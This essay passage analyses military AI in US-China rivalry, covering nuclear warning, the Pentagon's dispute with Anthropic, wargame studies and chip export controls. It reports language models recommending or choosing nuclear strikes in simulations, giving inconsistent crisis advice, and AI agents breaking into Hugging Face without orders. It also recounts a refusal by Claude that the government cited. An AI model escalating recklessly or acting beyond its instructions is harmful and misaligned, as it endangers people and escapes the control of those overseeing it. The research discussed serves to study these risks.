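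Almost nothing is publicly known about the use of AI in ordinary intelligence analysis. When an analyst tells a president or a party leader what the other side is planning, outsiders generally can't know whether AI selected the intercepts or wrote the first draft of the report.

### Nuclear warning and command

Errors would do the most harm in nuclear command and control. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wants AI to process sensor data faster and speed up human decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve those decisions but must never make them.

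China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warheads landed. China has been building early-warning satellites and large radars that would support this.

The new posture gives Chinese leaders minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, which creates demand for software that can interpret the signals quickly. It is not publicly known whether the PLA has installed AI for that purpose. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied were unlikely to show this, because they were unclassified and included no major weapons systems. The Lima statement would allow such software.

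Washington also worries that AI could threaten these systems from outside. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 the administration discussed with AI companies how to review new models for dangers, including risks to the communications networks linked to nuclear weapons. The review exempted open models, the kind that many Chinese companies release.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

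The most public argument over limits on American military AI has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, and it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

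On 3 March, Hegseth used two separate laws to bar Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Until then, officials had reserved the label "supply chain risk" for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

American forces still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and they had reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), which relays Al Jazeera. The reports do not establish which decisions it influenced in either case. The Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but said about a month later that they did not have to do so immediately.

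In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one law and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, so the government did not have to show hostile intent in the Washington case.

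The government's evidence included one occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers and another when Anthropic said a possible operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon said it feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

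Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

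Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two conditions, and hard to reconcile with Claude's having run inside Maven, a battlefield management program. He may have had an earlier version of the terms in mind, since the company's restrictions once filled 25 pages. He also said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for war activities.

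None of this proves that the Pentagon wants to build fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Its written policy already calls for human judgment over the use of force, and it says that the law should set the limits on lawful operations and suppliers shouldn't add more. But the dispute makes the November pledge look odd. On the same day that Bessent spoke of agreeing with China that humans should be involved in major military operations, Michael defended punishing an American company whose terms included a narrower version of the same idea. Washington apparently objects less to the restriction than to a company imposing it.

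### Does a lead of a few months matter?

Estimates put China's AI models about three to eight months behind America's. Some argue that a gap of this size matters little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If so, the two governments are competing for a lead that hardly affects the military balance, and should care more about the AI their armed forces have already installed.

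Maven is the best evidence that the Pentagon adopts AI slowly. The order to make it a permanent programme came nine years after the project was founded. Google, an early partner, withdrew after its employees protested, and responsibility for the work moved between Pentagon offices several times. In April 2025, Congress's audit office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider plan to connect sensors and commanders. Even replacing one language model with another is slow on classified networks, as Michael admitted when the break with Anthropic exposed how far the Pentagon had relied on a single supplier. The Chinese experts whom Bresnick read describe similar obstacles, and a better model would not remove most of them.

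But slow absorption cancels a lead only if the side that is behind absorbs models much faster. If both armies need five years to absorb a model, the one that starts seven months earlier also finishes seven months earlier. The Cipher Brief quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, making roughly this point when he says a three-month gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to work. The important comparison is therefore between the two armies' speeds, and the public evidence on that is poor. The PLA's short deadlines suggest haste, but a prototype delivered in six months may never reach a combat unit.

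Militaries also adopt new models faster once they have a platform for them. Claude was used in a major war less than a year and a half after its arrival on classified networks was announced, because Maven was already in place. The next model could take even less time. In hacking, the delay may nearly vanish, because a small team of specialists can try a new model as soon as it gets access, without retraining an army or refitting a command post. One recently departed senior American official compared giving up Mythos altogether to "unilateral disarmament". A few months' lead in hacking could matter a good deal, at least until the other side had fixed the flaws in its systems.

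McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's AI companies would also slow its military, because the PLA adopts commercial models. That is plausible where model quality limits the PLA. But for command and targeting, Chinese experts more often blame problems with data, sensors, communications and testing than with the models.

The absorption argument is therefore reasonably strong for large command systems and weak for cyber operations. It also makes a rule on AI in targeting awkward for Washington. On the public evidence, such a rule would today restrict a system that American forces use in war, but mostly prototypes in China. Beijing might find the rule easy to accept, and the Pentagon would have good reason to ask what the PLA has not disclosed.

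## Does AI in these decisions make war more likely?

The Pentagon would give up more than the PLA under a rule on AI in targeting, so Washington needs a good reason to accept one. The best reason would be that AI makes war between the two countries more likely. It probably does in some uses, though nobody has measured by how much. In missile warning, it could well make war less likely.

The United States and China have never been through a serious crisis with today's AI in both sides' command posts, so there is no direct evidence. Any answer has to rely on arguments about how such a crisis could go wrong, a few years of experiments on language models and on people, and the false alarms of the Cold War.

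### How it could happen

Suppose AI lets one army find and strike a target in ten minutes instead of two hours. The other army now has ten minutes to notice, work out what is going on and respond, so it buys AI too. Both armies now have less time to find out that a report was wrong, even though neither wanted to decide faster.

How dangerous faster analysis is depends on what sets the deadline for a decision. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, with or without AI. If AI cut the time needed to interpret radar signals from fifteen minutes to five, a president would gain ten minutes to think. In a conventional war, the deadline depends on how quickly the enemy can act, and a commander who saves ten minutes will be tempted to strike ten minutes earlier. Faster analysis should therefore help most in missile warning and do the most harm in a fast war of drones,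 ships and aircraft.

Even improvements to missile warning carry a risk. A government can launch before incoming warheads land only if it has fast warning that it trusts. Better warning could therefore speed up China's move towards early warning counterstrike, and the remaining errors would do far more damage under that posture.

Automation bias could turn a software error into a military one if a person acts on a machine's bad advice, or does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents involving friendly aircraft that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of relying on the automated settings. If the aircraft had been Chinese, the same failures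 could have started a crisis.

Errors might also spread across systems that are supposed to check each other. If a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and their faults are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But if one AI model interprets the signals from both, a flaw in the model could make both wrong together, in the worst case on one day in a hundred. The second sensor would then reassure people without adding much safety.

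An enemy could exploit such a flaw. Armies have always used decoys, but a trick that fools one copy of an image-recognition program will usually fool every copy. A third party that wanted Washington and Beijing to fight could also fake the signs of an attack. This danger is plausible, but the experiments on language models don't test it, because researchers give the models written descriptions of a crisis, not sensor data.

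Fear of the other side's AI could make war more likely even if that AI doesn't work. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would soon find their mobile missile launchers, they would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, or to let junior officers fire without waiting for orders.

### Language models in war games

The early experiments used models that are now long out of date. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, in simulations with eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

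*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's actions. Details of the set-up that have nothing to do with war can change the result, and this problem affects all of this research.

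Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of the newer experiments, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

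The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear moves, including threats, led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with a deadline.

The rules of the game probably explain much of this result. On each turn, Payne awarded territory to the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore tended to lose territory and could get nothing in return. He also discounted threats against cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models saw the options without their numerical scores, but they could see which side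 was gaining territory.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that their opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the country's independence, and he instructed them that "all options must be considered". Random accidents could also raise a nuclear-level move by one to three steps. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that an accident raised to all-out war.

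Payne's deadline was a final turn, after which the side with more territory won. It did not give the models less time to think, so its effect does not support the worry about time. He also used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, including an imminent nuclear attack and the threatened overthrow of the government, and he concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. The result does support a narrower concern about testing these systems, which is that a model that looks restrained in a calm test may behave very differently when restraint means certain defeat.

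### Models as advisers

Payne's models acted as heads of state, and he points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Armies are more likely to use them for advice. Two studies from August 2026 tested something closer to that advisory role and reached almost opposite results.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend what a real country should do in 151 scenarios. About half were crises, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models gave about 380,000 answers, with no points to earn or game to win. In the crises, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of their answers, depending on the model.

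Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise the only side with nuclear weapons in a board game. Launching them always won the game, the opponent could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians. Five models recommended a launch in most runs of every version, including the one where their side was already winning easily.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

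| Experiment | Role of GPT-5.2 | Reward | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | National leader | Territory for escalating further than the opponent | 9 of 14 games |
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game | Certain victory for launching | 93 to 100 percent of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country | None | Under 2 percent of crisis answers |

Part of the gap exists because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns for each of two players. If each player chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time, independently on each turn, it would happen at least once in nearly half of such games, so a small rate of terrible advice adds up over a long crisis. But nearly half is still far below 95 percent, and the rest of the gap probably comes from what each researcher told the models and rewarded them for.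 A headline figure from any of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to what a model would recommend in a real command post.

A stronger finding is that the same model often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something non-nuclear at least once. A staff officer who asks once will see one recommendation and its rationale, with no sign that asking again might have produced a very different one.

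Irrelevant instructions can matter just as much. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of the runs in which its side was far ahead. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, which was already the language of the prompt, the rate rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gap between 93 percent and the other two is too large to dismiss as chance. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English, so these studies cannot show how prompts in Chinese would change the advice.

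The evidence on whether different models make the same mistakes is mixed. In the crisis questions, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers, so two armies with different models would not automatically make the same mistakes. However, seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

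Better instructions may partly fix models' tendency to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier wargame design and reported substantially less escalation. That is encouraging, but if a user's instructions can reduce escalation, different instructions could presumably increase it.

### Do people defer to the machine?

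Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team all left out the human who would receive the advice. Horowitz and Kahn studied how people respond to advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives AI to tens of thousands of users after a short course may therefore end up with many people who know a little and rely on it too much.

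Soldiers may do better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to misjudge the algorithm and had better calibrated trust in it.

This is only mildly reassuring. The researchers had published results from the public survey by June 2023, so the cadets had nearly two more years to get used to chatbots, and some of their advantage may come from that rather than from military training. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey. Those who did answered in safety and took a median of twelve minutes, which is very different from working through a queue of targets on the third night of a war.

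More accurate software would not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because an officer who has watched a program label 500 vehicles correctly will probably stop checking its labels, and has good reason to.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

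On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter planes took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

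In both cases, people considered that the alarm might be false. Petrov also took into account how a nuclear war would probably start and how new the equipment was, neither of which was in the satellite's data. Someone could program a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but it is much harder to write software that treats its own warnings as unreliable for reasons its designers did not foresee.

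These cases do not prove that a human in the process prevents war. In 1979 the officers doubted the alarm and checked it, but they found the answer in data from other machines. An AI system with access to the same satellites and radars might have found it sooner. Petrov had no authority to launch, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the alarm as a real attack. They might well have waited for radar too. We are also able to study the alarms that people handled correctly partly because they did not end in nuclear war. Payne makes a similar point about the record of nuclear restraint since 1945, which includes only crises that ended without nuclear use.

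The stage at which Petrov worked matters more for the talks than his heroism. He interpreted warnings, well before anyone would have chosen a response. If software had replaced him and reported the false alarm as a confirmed attack, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision to launch, as the Lima statement requires, but they would have made it based on false information.

### How AI could make war less likely

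Even without AI, people sometimes start wars because they misunderstand what the other side is doing. AI could reduce that risk by giving leaders better information, so they have less reason to assume the worst. Software that compares thousands of satellite images could show that a Chinese exercise near Taiwan looks like last year's exercise rather than an invasion. Given enough examples, it could also recognize sunlight on clouds instead of mistaking it for a missile launch.

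People can also do harm by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented the shootdown, because humans made the mistake.

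The experiments also don't show that human advisers are calmer than language models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with business students in four crisis simulations. In the three simulations with a second round, both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crisis went on. The models mostly justified their choices with appeals to cooperation, stability and lower risk, unlike the ruthless leaders in Payne's games.

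Solopova and colleagues also found that the models often disagreed with the students. A model made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 percent in the second. This is hard to interpret because the students were not experts, and another group of students might have disagreed with them just as often. Jensen and colleagues did not compare their models with people, so we can't tell from their study whether experienced officials would recommend nuclear threats more or less often than the models did.

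The argument for AI is strongest where it makes information more accurate, and weaker where someone has to predict what an enemy will do. In one of Payne's games, Gemini's output included a warning that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, but Gemini predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 struck on that turn. Human intelligence services have made the same kind of mistake, and there is little sign yet that a language model would prevent it.

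### The evidence at each stage

The evidence of danger is weakest for gathering information. More sensors and faster translation should usually help a government understand what is happening, and a false signal does little harm as long as an independent source can contradict it. Deception remains a risk, which is a reason to keep sources independent of each other but not a good reason to keep AI out of this stage.

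AI's effect on interpretation is harder to judge, and this stage matters most for nuclear weapons. AI could prevent the next false alarm or lead people to believe it. It is well documented that people rely too much on machines, but the experiments measured mistakes in identifying aircraft, not the outbreak of wars. The evidence supports keeping people at this stage who have the time, training and separate source of information they need to challenge the software, but it does not support banning AI from early warning.

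There is good evidence that a general-purpose language model should not recommend responses in a crisis without close checking. Whether or not it is more aggressive than a human, it is not ready for the job if its advice can change from a conventional response to a nuclear threat when someone asks again. This finding doesn't extend to every decision-support system, because none of these experiments tested programs with much narrower tasks, such as ranking aircraft by fuel and distance.

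When AI acts by itself, a mistake can reach the other country as an attack before anyone can stop it. No experiment has measured how much this raises the risk of war, but AI agents have already broken into Hugging Face without being ordered to. The case for requiring human approval is strongest for attacks on another state's forces or networks, because the other government has to guess whether the attack was deliberate. It is weakest for last-second defence, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which could sink the ship while they wait for approval to fire.

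## What do chip export controls achieve?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The policy is meant to limit China's military use of AI, and it does not depend on any promise from Beijing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on the grounds that China was using advanced computing "to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also cited intelligence analysis, nuclear weapons design and the surveillance of citizens.

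American officials defend chip controls partly as an indirect limit on use, because an army without enough computing power cannot run its decisions through AI, whether or not its government has agreed to limits. The controls have probably slowed the training of China's best models. They do much less to keep AI out of Chinese command posts, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

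### Which chips need a licence

American export rules apply even to chips that never enter the United States. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the US Commerce Department claims authority over them because TSMC uses American technology to make them. The seller needs a licence if the chip is powerful enough and the buyer is in China or, since 2023, has its headquarters or parent company there. Commerce reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them.

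To decide whether a chip is powerful enough, Commerce uses a score now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. AI chips typically run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the score is about the same at either length. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a chip performing 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The chip scores 4,800 either way, which was the threshold in 2022. Commerce uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed but excludes the gain from skipping zeros, which doubles the speed Nvidia advertises for some of its chips.

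Nvidia's published specifications give these scores for the three chips at the centre of the dispute:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 330% | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 49% | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 330% | 4,800 |

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

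Total processing performance (TPP) is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, but a poor guide to how well it runs a finished model. A chip running a language model has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, which makes it quite good for running a model in a command post, even though it is a bad chip for building a frontier model.

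### From the first rule to the H200

Under the 2022 controls, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Fast connections matter in training, where thousands of chips work on one model. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but a slower connection, and sold it legally to China. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

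The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection test, so the H800 needed a licence too, and added limits that covered some chips scoring below 4,800. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, because chips could reach China through them. Commerce would presume approval for most buyers there that had no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

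The Trump administration then changed direction twice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December, Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, for a 25 percent share. In eight months, the administration went from blocking a chip that scored half the 2022 threshold to allowing one that scored more than three times the threshold.

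The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the current licensing policy for these chips, which dates from 15 January 2026. Commerce reviews an export to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. All three chips in the table meet both conditions. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so Commerce still presumes denial for it.

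The sale must also meet several other conditions. The exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they are exported. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the sale must not break existing rules on military buyers.

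The January policy covers only chips going from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. Oddly, Commerce therefore treats chips that China's government could seize more favourably than chips in a country where it has no such power.

Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200 so far, even though the American offer to sell it is the most generous since 2022. Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips and had already urged them to avoid the H20.

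### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies had less reason to buy chips while they could rent them. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover selling such a company computing time, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly because their data centres served Chinese customers.

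Commerce addressed this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in effect from 19 November. The rule requires a licence to rent Chinese companies chips with a combined TPP above 12 million, whether at one data centre or across several that share their workload. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the scores in the table give nearly the same number.

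DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so 750 H100s could have trained it in roughly five months if they had worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips. Frontier models now take far more computing, and the rule would make training one impractical without a licence. But running a model doesn't require one enormous cluster, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold in all of them.

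The chip rules exempt "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent any number of chips to recommend shoes, but it needs a licence, as a military contractor would, to train a large language model on more than the threshold amount. This is one of the few places where the rules depend on how someone uses the computing power.

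According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when a data centre's computing power is used to train models for Chinese entities, so hiring someone else to do the training does not avoid it. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commerce will review these applications case by case, so it may let some of the business continue.

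Enforcement relies mostly on sellers. According to the National Law Review, a chip exporter has to ask whether a foreign data centre operator has checked who owns its customers, and an operator that cannot answer counts as a warning sign. The US Commerce Department has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

Under the same rule, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent and the seller reports the sale. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show it when they don't know the designer well. The foundry change is meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering chips in Taiwan through front companies, but it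 also affects designers in friendly countries. Those in Israel cannot qualify for "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless the Commerce Department has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule on renting may not survive a legal challenge. Commerce used to advise companies that selling computing capacity fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce also supported a bill in Congress that would have given it power over remote access. That support suggests Commerce did not think it already had this power. It now claims that its 2023 rule banned such rentals all along, but a data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument against that claim.

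### How much computing a command post needs

No army publishes how much computing power its decision-support systems use, but DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. Training V3 therefore took as much computation as running it on about 44 trillion tokens.

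Suppose an army had 80,000 users, the number CSIS inferred for Maven, and each put 100,000 tokens a day through the model, roughly the length of a novel. The army would need about 15 years to use as much computation as training the model took. A command post with 100 such users would need about 12,000 years.

The hardware for one command post is modest too. V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H20s. The PLA could equip a hundred headquarters with 800 chips, and few people would notice the loss in a market where Nvidia sells them by the million.

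These figures are rough, and some military work takes far more computing power. Software that watches video from hundreds of drones at once runs continuously. A hacking campaign could use thousands of AI agents day and night, and hundreds of agents already took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Models that reason at length before answering also produce many more tokens per question. Chip controls could therefore restrict large cyber operations more than strike planning.

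A program that labels vehicles in one drone's video can run on a small chip aboard the drone. In 2022 the US Commerce Department created a lower export-control category for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second but fall below the main threshold. It required a licence for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but not to ordinary buyers in China. Separate rules cover known military buyers, but they depend on the seller knowing who the buyer is.

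Weapons designers use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions and the airflow around hypersonic missiles, and the 2022 rule also restricted parts for supercomputers. A shortage of chips plausibly matters more in weapons design than in a command post, but it limits what weapons China can build, not how its officers decide to use them.

### Where the PLA could get it

Decision support requires only a small amount of computing, and the PLA has several ways to get it. Export controls would have to block nearly all of them to keep AI out of the PLA's headquarters.

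Many suitable chips are already in China. Nvidia sold H800s there legally for about seven months in 2023 and H20s for longer, and export controls can't bring them back. China also makes its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is far too few for an industry trying to match American companies, but plenty for an army that takes the first few thousand. The figure is more than a year old.

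China also gets AI chips through smuggling. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. The uncertainty hardly matters for military purposes, since even 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers.

Rented capacity is an army's least useful source of computing power. An army would be unwise to send targeting data to a commercial data centre in Malaysia, where a foreign government could read the data or shut the centre down in a crisis. The November rule therefore affects the PLA mainly through the companies that train models the PLA might later adopt.

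Finished models are the easiest part for the PLA to obtain, because it can download one that a Chinese company has published, and no chip rule applies to the download. Washington has also dropped a control on models themselves. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the parameters of some advanced unpublished models, though Commerce never enforced it. Holland & Knight lists that control among the provisions the November rule removed.

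A shortage of good chips can still make China's military AI worse, because weaker hardware may leave the PLA with small models like the DeepSeek one that its own experts criticized. But if the PLA ends up with less reliable software and doesn't use it any less, the controls could make a mistake in a crisis more likely, and with it an accidental war.

### The effect on frontier models

The controls are most likely to work on training, because it needs thousands of good chips in one place for months. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had a motive to excuse any shortfall, but he said this even though he also had a motive to reassure his customers.

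The usual measure of the controls' effect is how long Chinese developers take to match an American model's score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and measures how long after an American model the best Chinese model reached the same level. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That average is within the range of other estimates, which run from three to eight months.

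Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would have been without the controls, so its size can't show what they achieved. American companies also have more money and had a head start, which widen the gap. Chinese developers can narrow it without any new chips by studying published research and training on the answers that American models give. And for much of the period China could legally buy H800 or H20 chips, so a small gap in 2024 or 2025 is weak evidence that strict controls would fail.

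Most of the damage from a chip shortage may also not show up in the gap between the best American and Chinese models. A company can use most of its chips to train one excellent model and then have too few left to serve its customers or test ideas for the next one. The best Chinese model would then look only a few months behind, while the country as a whole ran far less AI. For an economy, or for an army that wanted thousands of agents working at once, total computing power could matter more than when one model reached a certain score.

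Renting had eased that shortage. If the Institute for Progress is right that renting could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, the November rule could in principle deprive Chinese companies of up to that much. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because Commerce can grant licences, recommendation software is exempt and some customers will split their rentals. At the end of November the rule had been in force for less than two weeks, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

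On balance, the controls have probably delayed Chinese frontier models, but nobody has measured well by how much. The PLA adopts commercial models, so it also experiences some of this delay, which probably matters most for hacking.

### Sell the older chips, or keep them back?

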